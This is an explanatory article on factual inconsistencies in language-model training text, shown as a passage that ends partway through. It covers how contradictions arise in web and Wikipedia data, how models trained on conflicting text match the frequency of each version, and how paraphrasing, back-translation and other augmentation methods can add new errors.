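# Factual inconsistency in training text: how augmentation and pseudo-labels add it, and what it does to models

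## What counts as a factual inconsistency in training text

A factual inconsistency is a pair of statements in the same corpus that cannot both be true. The corpus is all the text on which developers train a language model. For the largest models, it contains trillions of words and word-parts, mostly from the web. The people who wrote this text disagreed, copied one another's mistakes and described a world that kept changing. Developers add more inconsistencies, usually unintentionally, when they enlarge a corpus with text that a model has rewritten or generated. Careful reference works contain inconsistencies too. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it.

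### How a model learns from text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. After "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in" (an invented bridge, used as the example throughout), a model might give the token "1932" a probability of 0.6, "the" 0.1, and so on through its vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Answering a question works the same way, because an answer is a probable continuation of a question.

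Jurafsky and Martin explain training with a game that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. One player uncovers a passage word by word, while the other guesses each word before seeing it and learns the right one after a wrong guess. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this process over billions of tokens or more. At every position, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make the token that follows in the text more probable in future.

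When a model is trained to predict text, the correct prediction is whatever the document contains. If the document dates a bridge to the wrong year, the correct prediction is that wrong year. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, notes that models are trained on inaccuracies and fiction along with everything else, and that the training objective has no explicit way to separate true from false.

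Two later kinds of training resemble pretraining. Continued pretraining uses the same task on new documents, such as a company's manuals. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses, to teach particular behaviour, such as following instructions.

When text for any of these stages runs short, developers can make more in two common ways. Data augmentation means making new training examples by altering or rewriting existing ones, or by generating new ones from them. For example, a developer might have a model turn an encyclopedia entry on the bridge into ten paraphrases and a dialogue. A pseudo-label is an answer, label or text that a model wrote and that a developer treats as a correct training target. The model that writes pseudo-labels is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. In self-training, the teacher is the student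 itself or an earlier version of it. The two methods overlap, since a paraphrase that one model writes and another trains on is both augmentation and a pseudo-label.

### Four faults

Suppose the Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1932. A corpus can go wrong about it in at least four ways.

1. Documents contradict each other. One page gives 1932 as the year of opening, another gives 1923. This is the factual inconsistency.
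2. A statement is false. A page gives 1923. This is a factual error, whether or not the true year appears anywhere else.
3. A rewrite departs from its source. A paraphrase contains something that the original paragraph does not support. Such a rewrite lacks faithfulness.
4. A label does not fit its text. Someone, or some program, has filed a paragraph about the bridge under "sport".

A checker finds contradictions by comparing a statement with the rest of the corpus, and errors by comparing it with facts about the world. It checks a rewrite against its source and a label against the text it was assigned to. People often confuse these comparisons, and a tool that does one well can be useless for another.

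A factual inconsistency is a conflict between passages in a corpus, so a corpus can be consistent and still wrong. If every page about a bridge copies the same wrong year from a misprinted guidebook, searching the corpus won't reveal the mistake. Semnani and colleagues distinguish looking for inconsistencies from ordinary fact-checking. Fact-checking against a corpus assumes that the corpus is consistent, so the search may stop at the first passage that supports or refutes a claim. Looking for inconsistencies means continuing until something refutes the claim or no relevant passages remain. In their example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated the title 23 years earlier, to the year of his birth. A fact-checker who found the correct passage first would have approved the 1515 date without seeing the table.

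If two statements about the world contradict each other, at least one is false. Both may be false, as when one text dates a bridge to 1923, another dates it to 1933, and neither is right. A checker can find the contradiction without knowing which statement is wrong, which makes inconsistency practical to search for. A contradiction can occur without any error about the real world only in unusual cases, such as a novel that dates its imaginary bridge differently in two chapters.

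A rewrite can be unfaithful to its source and still be true, though people readily confuse unfaithfulness with falsehood. If a source page gives the wrong year, 1923, and the paraphrasing model writes 1932 because it learned the right year in pretraining, the paraphrase is true but unfaithful, whereas one that kept 1923 would be faithful but false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) reports a real case, in which a model's summary of a news article about the London mayoral election correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not mention. Such cases were rare in the paper's sample, where more than 90% of the additions from outside the source were wrong. That percentage may well differ for current models, but the distinction still applies.

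Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turned the distinction into two tests of a model's answer against a short reference answer. The answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the correctness test only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. The tests agree when the answer is right and adds nothing, when it adds a false detail, and when it is wrong. They disagree when the answer adds a true detail. If the reference is "1932" and the ferry existed, the answer "1932, when it replaced the ferry" is unfaithful but correct. The correctness test is of limited use on a corpus because it counts any contradiction of the reference as a mistake. This is reasonable when the reference is a checked answer from a question set, but not when it is a web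 page. For example, the test would count the paraphrase that corrected 1923 as a mistake.

The word "hallucination" covers more than one of these faults, and authors define it differently. Maynez and colleagues used it for content that the source document does not support, whether or not the content is true. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses it for output inconsistent with the user's input or with the training data. Under that definition, a student model that learned only from pages with 1923 and answers 1923 is wrong but has not hallucinated. For preparing a corpus, the useful definition is a wide one that covers any content in model-written text that is false or that its source does not support, because both kinds end up in the next model's training data.

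Labels can also be inconsistent with the text they describe. A paragraph wrongly labelled "sport" may be true, consistent with every other document and written by a person, so the fault lies only in the pairing. A label can even be wrong when it states a fact. Suppose a passage gives the year 1923, the question is "According to the passage, when did the bridge open?", and the target answer is 1932, the true year. Training on many such examples would teach a student model to answer without regard to the passage. Valjakka and colleagues document labelling errors in hallucination benchmarks, whose builders have a model answer questions, then use a program to mark each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference. On 900 answers that a person had also marked, programs that in effect tested whether answers were faithful to the reference erred mostly by marking correct answers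 as hallucinated. Sometimes no single label fits. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of conflicting information in language data, gives the sentence "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich", which most annotators marked as negative in sentiment and a minority as neutral.

### Hard cases

"Cannot both be true" can be read strictly or loosely. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) distinguishes a strict logical definition, on which no possible world makes both sentences true, from a looser one, on which both are extremely unlikely to be true at once. It adopts the looser one, so "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" count as contradictory, although each could have sold the other a boat. A training corpus needs the looser definition too. "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1932" and "Lorries crossed the Tarnwick Bridge every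 day in 1925" are logically compatible, since the town might have used the bridge for seven years before its official opening, but one of them is probably wrong.

Some clashes can be detected only with outside knowledge. A statement that the bridge opened "in the year Calvin Coolidge became president" conflicts with an opening date of 1932, because Coolidge took office in 1923. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a benchmark paper on political statements, uses "factual inconsistency" only for clashes of this sort and calls the rest surface contradictions. Its example is a politician who promises both extensive social benefits and minimal taxes. These promises are in tension, but they don't meet the definition used here because a government with oil revenue might keep both.

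Facts that change over time are the most common reason that consistent statements seem to contradict each other. "The crossing costs sixpence" and "The crossing is free" may each have been true when written. Liu and Roth use the example of the chief executive of Amazon Web Services. Matt Garman has held the post since June 2024, but a model's stored answer may still be Andy Jassy. Such pairs are consistent with or without dates, but without them neither a reader nor a model can reconcile the two statements. Dates reconcile two statements only if the world changed between them, not if only people's knowledge of it did. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) tests models on a dataset that sorts facts into static, temporal and disputable. An opening year is a static fact, so a 1950 newspaper that gives it as 1923 and a 2020 website that gives it as 1932 conflict despite their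 different dates.

Two things may share a name. If one Tarnwick Bridge is in Yorkshire and another is in New Zealand, both opening years can be right. George Washington is the name of both the first American president and a jazz trombonist born in 1907. Every automatic system that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused such namesakes and reported inconsistencies that weren't there. De Marneffe and colleagues counted a contradiction only when both texts concerned the same event. They assumed, as readers do, that matching descriptions refer to the same thing unless something suggests otherwise. That assumption is safer for events that rarely happen. Two reports that place President Kennedy's murder in different cities contradict each other because he was murdered only once. Two reports of attacks on convoys in Iraq with different casualties probably describe two attacks. A bridge normally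 opens once, so two opening years are more likely to be a real contradiction, unless the bridge burned down and opened again.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to treat fiction. It holds that any judgement of truth presupposes a reference world, meaning whatever fixes the facts for the purpose at hand, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in the world of the stories, though not in the real London. A novel in which the Tarnwick Bridge opens in 1890 therefore does not contradict a county history that gives another year. But if someone cuts the novel into training passages and the title page is lost, the sentence about the bridge looks like a factual claim with the wrong year.

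Rounding alone does not make two figures inconsistent. A span of "about 500 metres" agrees with one of 503, and "the early 1930s" agrees with 1932. But 1932 and 1933 do not agree, and such small differences are common. Of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected from Wikipedia, 23% involved numbers, often years, that differed by one unit.

Conflicting opinions, such as one critic finding a bridge handsome and another finding it hideous, are not factual inconsistencies, and Liu and Roth rightly put them in a separate category. Researchers disagree about reported beliefs. "The mayor believes the bridge opened in 1923" and "The bridge opened in 1932" can both be true. Semnani and colleagues treat flagging such a pair as a mistake, whereas de Marneffe and colleagues deliberately marked opposing reported views as contradictions, because an analyst comparing accounts of an event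 would want to see them. Semnani and colleagues' policy fits training text better, since the sentence about the mayor is accurate as written. It becomes inaccurate if a paraphrase drops "the mayor believes".

### The simplest prediction

The training program receives none of these verdicts, only the words before the year and the year itself. Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in", followed by 1932 in 70 of them and 1923 in the other 30. Suppose also that nothing else in the documents distinguishes the two groups, and that each year is a single token.

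The training loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If the model gives 1932 a probability of p and 1923 the remaining 1 − p, the average loss over the 100 documents is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero when 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, or p = 0.7. The curve bends upward on both sides, so this is its lowest point.

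| Probability given to 1932 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

A model that gives the correct year a probability of 0.9 has a higher loss than one that splits its probability evenly, because the 30 documents with 1923 add so much to its loss.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) states this result for any context. If the model could represent every possible function of its input, the loss would be lowest when the model gave each next token a probability equal to the number of times it follows that context in the corpus, divided by the number of times the context occurs. This is frequency matching, in which the model gives each competing statement a probability equal to its share of the training text. Fine-tuning on example responses uses the same loss (*Know When You're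 Wrong*, 2026), so the result holds there too. It does not cover training stages that reward responses people prefer or answers a program can verify, because those stages have different objectives.

This depends heavily on the condition that nothing else distinguishes the documents. If all 30 pages with 1923 began with the name of the same guidebook, a model could predict 1923 after that name and 1932 everywhere else, and bring the loss to zero. Real models also do not always reach the minimum. Izzo found a near-perfect match in only about 20% of the contexts sampled, and Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that the outcome can depend on whether the errors follow a rule.

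When a model does match the frequencies in its training text, its answers depend on how the developer chooses tokens from its output probabilities. Always taking the most probable token gives the correct answer, 1932, every time, while sampling according to the probabilities gives 1923 in 30% of answers. If the split were 51 documents to 49, the most probable answer would still always be right, but sampled answers would be wrong 49% of the time. A test that checks only the most probable answer therefore doesn't show how evenly the corpus is split.

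Suppose a developer adds two faithful paraphrases of each of the 30 wrong pages and none of the others, and every paraphrase keeps the words about the opening. The corpus now has 90 documents with 1923 and 70 with 1932. A model with the lowest possible loss gives the wrong year a probability of 0.56, so its most probable answer switches abruptly from 1932 to 1923 and is false every time.

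## Finding and counting contradictions in human-written text

Semnani and colleagues searched English Wikipedia for contradictions and attribute them to outdated information, human error and editors not knowing about related content in other articles. For example, an editor might correct the opening year in an article on a bridge without knowing that the articles on the town, the river and the engineer mention the bridge and may still give the old year.

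In one of their examples, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age as 29 when a minister commissioned Costa to design a government building in 1936. Costa's own article gives a birth date in 1902, which makes him 34. Niemeyer turned 29 that year, so a writer may have confused the two men's ages. Writers can also disagree because they define something differently. For example, one page may measure a bridge from tower to tower and another from bank to bank.

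Outdated information can stay on Wikipedia for years. Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, summarises research by Shi, Yu and colleagues on 1,181 Wikipedia citations of papers that journals later retracted. In 71.6% of cases, an editor had added the citation either before the retraction or afterwards without mentioning it. These citations stayed in place for a median of 1,344 days, or more than three and a half years. Bayer also covers work by Cappa, Kong and colleagues on tables in different language editions of Wikipedia. Volunteers write and update each edition separately, so the editions disagree, and a multilingual corpus includes all the versions.

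Many other websites have no editors. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for the release date of the rapper Kendrick Lamar's first album. The first ten results suggested July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

Wikipedia's editors mark some contradictions with warning tags. Hou, Pascale and colleagues collected about 1,200 articles with these tags for WikiContradict, a set of 253 conflicts that tests how models answer from contradictory passages. In a passage that Bayer quotes, they note that people who turn Wikipedia into pretraining data typically remove the tags and keep the text.

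### Machine-written text in human corpora

Text that developers collect as human writing now includes machine writing, even on Wikipedia. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students, describes running all 3,078 new articles its participants had written since 2022 through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written or AI-written. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, as AI-written, and none of those dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

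The staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles. They expected citations of invented sources but found them in only 7%. More than two-thirds had a less visible fault, in which a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. These sentences are unfaithful to their sources, but some may still be true, so the check does not measure how many statements are false or contradictory. It also covers only newcomers from one organisation's courses, and Wiki Education has no good way to tell how much AI text Pangram misses.

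English Wikipedia banned adding chatbot text in March 2026, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The share of Wiki Education students' contributions flagged for AI text peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%, after the organisation began training participants and emailing them about AI. Most of the flags are on drafts and exercises, and staff remove flagged text from live articles.

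The ban still allows AI-assisted translation. Wiki Education's figures don't show how often translations depart from their originals, but even a faithful translation can add a contradiction. If the German article on a bridge gives a different year from the English one, translating it accurately brings the disagreement into the English edition.

Machine text can also re-enter a corpus through human editors. Pangram flagged some students' drafts because the students had copied an AI-written section from an existing article as a starting point. A developer who treats Wikipedia as purely human writing will therefore include some machine text, some of it under the names of people who didn't generate it. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's technology chief, warns in the organisation's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that AI also makes it much easier to write promotional text in Wikipedia's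 neutral tone. Chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation.

### Searching a corpus fact by fact

Semnani and colleagues at Stanford University built CLAIRE (Corpus-Level Assistant for Inconsistency Recognition), a program to find contradictions. The procedure has four steps, and the last requires a person.

A model first splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information and make sense on their own. From "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1932 and cost £40,000", it should extract "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1932" and "The Tarnwick Bridge cost £40,000". "It cost £40,000" would be useless because nobody could tell what to search for. Splitting often goes wrong. When Semnani and colleagues assembled a test set, people compared 1,880 suspicious-looking facts with the paragraphs they came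 from and kept only 955. Badly extracted facts are likely to contradict other pages and so look suspicious, so an ordinary sample would probably contain fewer of them.

The second step is retrieval. Comparing every fact with every other is impractical because the paper's extrapolation implies about 2.4 billion facts in English Wikipedia, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs. A program instead converts each passage and table into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the ones whose numbers are closest to those for the fact in question. CLAIRE takes up to ten actions, choosing each based on what it has already read. It can run a search that returns 15 passages, look up an unfamiliar term, or ask for an account of people and things that share a name.

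Next, the model judges whether the passages support the fact, refute it or do neither. Sometimes no single passage refutes a fact, but several together do. One Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second places the sentence on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that seal to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. A program that judged each passage separately would probably miss the conflict. CLAIRE scores each fact from 0 to 1 so that a reviewer can start with the most likely contradictions.

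Finally, a person checks what the program flagged. Besides the namesakes and rounded figures described in the previous section, CLAIRE had trouble with translated titles, such as a Japanese album called both "DoriMusu 1" and "Dreams 1", and with changes in scholarly opinion. The annotators Semnani and colleagues hired spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact, even with the program's evidence in front of them.

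### The count for Wikipedia

To estimate how common contradictions are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 atomic facts at random from Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those. The arithmetic is short:

- share of facts: p = 23/700 = 0.0329
- standard error: √(p(1 − p)/700) = 0.00674
- margin at 99% confidence: 2.576 × 0.00674 = 0.0174

The result is 3.3% ± 1.7%, or 1.6% to 5.0%. The formula is rough when the count is as small as 23. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that is more accurate for small counts, is 1.9% to 5.5%.

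Semnani and colleagues call the 3.3% figure a lower bound because nobody checked the 656 facts that CLAIRE did not flag, and it may have missed contradictions among them. CLAIRE also could not find conflicts within a single article, such as between a paragraph and a table, because it was instructed to search all of Wikipedia except the article that the fact came from. But 3.3% is only the best estimate of the lower bound, and sampling error could have pushed it up. A more cautious reading is that at least 1.6% of the facts contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia.

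Across the whole encyclopedia, the interval corresponds to 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts. Editors have put warning tags on about 1,200 articles, which cover very few of these facts, and Semnani and colleagues found that editors had already resolved many of the tagged cases. People could not check the rest by hand, because if CLAIRE flagged 6.3% of all facts, as it did in the sample, checking every flag at 6.5 minutes each would take about 16 million hours.

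The paper's rates by subject are hard to reconcile with 3.3%. They range from 5.6% for mathematics to 14.3% for society and social sciences, 16.9% for everyday life and 17.7% for history. Part of the difference is that the appendix chart counts "potentially inconsistent" claims, the paper's term for claims the program flagged before anyone confirmed them. The chart's ten percentages add up to about 115, so they can't be shares of one total and are presumably shares of the claims within each subject.

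The subject rates still don't fit the sample of 700 that the paper attributes them to. The sample's overall flag rate was 6.3%, while nine of the ten subjects have rates of 9.4% or more. Both can be true only if mathematics made up over 80% of the sample, or if much of the sample fell outside the ten subjects. The chart may rank the subjects correctly, with history more prone to contradiction than mathematics, but 17.7% is not a reliable estimate of the share of Wikipedia's historical facts that contradict one another.

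Semnani and colleagues applied the same method to two datasets that other researchers had built from Wikipedia. FEVEROUS pairs claims with verdicts on whether Wikipedia supports or refutes them. Of the claims marked as supported, 7.3% ± 0.5% also have evidence against them elsewhere in Wikipedia. AmbigQA is a set of questions and answers, and 4.0% ± 1.1% of its examples conflict with something in the matching version of Wikipedia. The rate may be higher in FEVEROUS partly because some claims combine several facts. If each fact has a 3.3% chance of being contradicted, a claim that combines two has a chance of about 6.5%. In both datasets, a system can lose marks for repeating what Wikipedia says on a different page.

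### What kinds of error, and how well programs find them

To study the errors more closely, Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent. The 331 inconsistent facts divide as follows.

| Kind of inconsistency | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers more than one unit apart | 31.7% |
| Numbers one unit apart | 23.0% |
| Direct negation, or a rival to a unique fact | 14.8% |
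| Differing definitions | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Identity of a person, organisation or place | 6.0% |
| Contradiction that requires inference | 2.7% |
| Category | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

The categories overlap. Many of the one-unit differences are in years, so errors about time make up more than the 7.9% listed. Bayer points out that the mix of errors may also differ from that in Wikipedia as a whole. The facts came from about 50,000 articles that volunteers have marked as important, and a program had already discarded every fact for which a simple search found no conflicting passage.

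On the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE's AUROC was 75.1%. This means that, given a random inconsistent fact and a random consistent one, it scored the inconsistent one higher about 75% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a perfect detector 100%. A simpler program that searched once and judged once reached 73.0%, so CLAIRE's elaborate search gained only about two points.

The published accuracy (69.3%) and F1 score (69.6%, which combines missed cases and false alarms) imply that CLAIRE caught about 86% of the inconsistent facts and that roughly two in five of its flags were wrong. Its true detection rate is probably lower than 86%, because the test left out the contradictions that are hardest to find.

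These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026) tested newer models on finding inconsistencies within single documents. GPT-5 suggested 196 possible inconsistencies in 50 scientific papers, and the researchers judged 136 of them (69%) to be real ones that the papers' authors had missed. But the best models missed almost half of the inconsistencies in the study's benchmark.

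False alarms matter more when contradictions are rare. In the ContraDoc collection, each contradictory document has exactly one sentence that contradicts the rest, such as "Zully never donated her kidney" in a story where she did. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o caught between 77% and 88% of these documents, depending on the set-up, and wrongly flagged about 30% of the sound ones. If 33 of 1,000 documents in a corpus contradicted themselves, GPT-4o with a 79% catch rate would flag 26 of them along with about 290 sound documents, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. Deleting every flagged document would remove nearly a third of the good text. Later sections discuss alternatives to deletion.

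Even an imperfect program can help people find inconsistencies faster. Semnani and colleagues asked eight experienced Wikipedia editors to look for inconsistencies in two articles, for 30 minutes each. In one session, the editors used a browser extension based on CLAIRE and no outside search. In the other, they could use anything except the extension, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said they felt more confident identifying them. However, the group was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. One editor found the frequent false alarms very annoying. Another noticed that the program treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive, and so wrongly flagged many buildings.

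### Conflicting answers on the web

For the wider web, researchers often cite the finding that a quarter of unambiguous questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. Liu and Roth repeat it in their survey, and *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting evidence, cites it as a finding about "contradictory evidence". The figure comes from the 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues with the question about Kendrick Lamar, and their definition of conflict is looser than contradiction.

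Liu and colleagues' dataset, QACC, contains 1,510 questions labelled unambiguous in AmbigQA. They searched Google for each question and showed up to ten results to a crowdworker, who considered each result separately and noted the answer it suggested. A question counted as a conflict if its results suggested more than one answer. This was true of 25% of the questions, and 10% had at least three different answers.

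A search result can suggest a different answer without contradicting the others, for example by mentioning the date of a related event. Liu and colleagues deliberately included such cases because they can mislead a model that answers from search results. Almost 40% of "how" questions produced conflicts, compared with about 20% of "who" questions, and many "how" questions allow more than one reasonable answer. Only one worker judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

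QACC and the Wikipedia study both drew on AmbigQA, yet their rates are 25% and 4.0%. Part of the difference comes from QACC's looser definition, and part may come from the quality of the pages. QACC also has up to ten results per question, and any of them can give a stray answer. If each of ten results had an independent 2.8% chance of giving one, about a quarter of questions would show at least one conflict. Websites copy one another, so real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows that 25% of questions can have conflicting results when far fewer than 25% of pages are wrong.

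### From Wikipedia to a pretraining corpus

None of these studies counts the contradictions in a web-scale pretraining corpus. Wikipedia is a small and unusually well-edited part of such a corpus, and Semnani and colleagues did not examine other languages or collections of medical, legal or academic text. Liu and colleagues examined only snippets of the pages Google ranked highest for short factual questions. A developer's filters may discard many of those pages and keep many that Google ranks low.

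Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a fact counts as inconsistent if anything in the corpus contradicts it. If 70 pages date the Tarnwick Bridge to 1932 and 30 date it to 1923, all 100 statements are inconsistent, including the 70 correct ones. So the 3.3% figure for Wikipedia is not an estimate of how many of its facts are false.

The share of inconsistent facts also rises as a corpus grows, even if writers make errors at the same rate. Suppose 1% of statements of a fact are wrong, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of 100 statements is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and with 1,000 statements at least one error is almost certain. A trillion-word corpus may repeat a well-known fact many thousands of times, so nearly every such fact would count as inconsistent.

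For a large corpus, it is useful to count the passages that support each sampled fact and those that refute it, since a model's answer can depend on the proportions. A sample of about 4,500 facts (1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.005²) is enough to estimate a contradiction rate of about 3% to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence.

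## Checking text made by data augmentation

Automatically rewriting pages for a corpus can turn one correct page into several wrong ones. The risk depends largely on the method, since some methods change a word or two and others write whole new documents. Suppose the source passage is "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1932 and cost £40,000. The ferry closed in 1934", and all of it is true.

### From swapped words to generated text

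The most limited methods change individual words. *Data Augmentation for Fake News Detection by Combining Seq2seq and NLI* (Glazkova, 2023) compares several methods on short news texts. The simplest is EDA, which replaces, inserts, exchanges and deletes words at random, each at a rate of about 10%. If it exchanges 1932 and 1934, both dates become wrong. Entity swapping replaces a name with another of the same type. If "Tarnwick Bridge" becomes "Holme Bridge", the text gives Holme Bridge the year and cost of Tarnwick Bridge. This does no harm when training a program to recognise names, but it is a problem when a model is supposed to learn facts from the text.

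In another method Glazkova tested, a program hides short stretches of a text and a language model fills the gaps. In a headline about Chinese people converting to Islam, the model replaced "Islam" with "Buddhism". In another headline, the Syrian Coalition condemned a massacre by the Russian air force, but in the new version the coalition killed the Russian air force in battle. In the bridge example, such a model might fill the gap after "opened in" with any plausible year.

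*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaces random tokens in the text that the model reads but leaves the tokens it has to predict unchanged, so the swaps don't train the model to predict false words. For example, the model might read "The Tarnwick lantern opened in" and still be trained to predict "1932".

Back-translation slightly rewords a text by translating it into another language, Chinese in Glazkova's case, and then back. Years written in digits should usually stay the same, but Chinese verbs have no tense, so "The crossing cost sixpence" could return as "The crossing costs sixpence", which is false if the crossing is now free. A name that the system spells by sound in Chinese may come back with a different spelling, such as "Tanwick". Translation systems can also amplify errors in their training data, which the next section covers.

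A paraphrasing model may change every sentence. It can write 1923 for 1932, drop a qualification such as "the mayor believes", or insert something it learned in pretraining. The risk grows when the developer wants a new genre as well as new wording. A bedtime story about the Tarnwick Bridge, for example, needs characters and events that the source passage lacks, so the model has to invent them. In *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation*, Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewrote documents for many combinations of genre and audience, producing a corpus of 770 billion tokens.

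Turning a document into questions and answers can also add claims the document does not support. For example, the question "Why did the ferry's owners oppose the bridge?" assumes that they opposed it, which the passage does not support, so the model has to invent a reason in its answer. Multiple-choice questions deliberately add wrong answers to the corpus as options, such as incorrect years. Arithmetic problems need numbers, so a model may make them up, such as 200 lorries crossing the bridge every day.

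Generating text from a prompt or a table gives the model the most freedom. From a table row with the bridge's name, year and cost, it might write a paragraph that adds an engineer and a royal visit. The row is then an incomplete annotation of the text, and a later section covers the effects of this fault. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, had a model write textbook chapters on topics drawn from web pages. These chapters have no source text, so a checker can test their truth and their consistency with the rest of the corpus, but not their faithfulness.

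### One source, several versions

Developers usually want their rewrites to differ, so they sample the model's output, and each rewrite has its own chance of error. If a model gets the year wrong in 10% of rewrites, the chance that at least one of five is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Some models do much worse. One small model, described below, gave unfaithful answers in 57% of its question-and-answer rewrites. If a model got the bridge's year wrong in 57% of rewrites, independently each time, the chance that exactly one of five rewrites was right would be 5 × 0.43 × 0.57⁴, or 23%. The chance that all five were wrong would be 6%.

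The effect on a student model depends on whether the false versions agree. Suppose the source gives the year 1932 and only one of five rewrites keeps it. If the other four give 1922, 1923, 1933 and 1942, the errors are random, and 1932 is still the most common year, appearing in two of the six documents. If all four give 1923, the error is coherent, and a student that matches frequencies assigns 1923 a probability of 0.67. Coherent errors are quite likely here because the same model is rewriting the same passage.

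### Why developers rewrite anyway

Models learn facts poorly from a single wording. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer, and pretrained small models on them. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the pretraining data.

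Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that with one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the facts in the models' internal activity. After training on one fixed wording, a model stored each fact across all the words of the biography. It could recite the text but could not recall the fact from a question that contained only the person's name. When the wording and order varied, the name was the main thing the versions had in common, and the model stored the facts with the name.

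Developers may not need to rewrite everything. Accuracy also rose for people with only one biography when other people in the corpus had several. Putting the questions and answers into pretraining, rather than saving them for fine-tuning, gave more than 85% accuracy without any rewriting. Mild changes, such as shuffling sentences or replacing "she" with the full name, also helped. These are among the safest kinds of augmentation, though shuffling can still separate "two years later" from the sentence it refers to.

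Work from 2026 still finds that more versions help. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rewrites of 200 Wikipedia passages, then tested it on 974 questions without showing it the passages. Five rewrites per passage gave 58.2% accuracy, and 27 gave 70.74%. They eventually made up to 3,200 rewrites of each passage. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers used a model to write 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language, including advertisements and forum replies. *PASTA* (2026) combines paraphrases with self-training for the same purpose. Rewriting at this scale takes a lot of computation, and Pulivarthi and colleagues designed their token-swapping method to reduce the need for it while using little computation itself.

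The error rate matters more than the number of errors. If 1% of 3,200 rewrites had the wrong year, 32 documents would contradict the source, but a student model that matches frequencies would still give the true year a probability of 0.99. Tang and colleagues tell their rewriting model to keep strictly to the source text, but it can't easily do that for two of their seven prompts, which ask for consequences that the source does not state and for case studies based on it.

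### What each check catches

A developer can check whether a rewrite is faithful to its source by measuring their similarity, matching names and numbers, testing whether the source implies the rewrite, or having a language model judge the pair.

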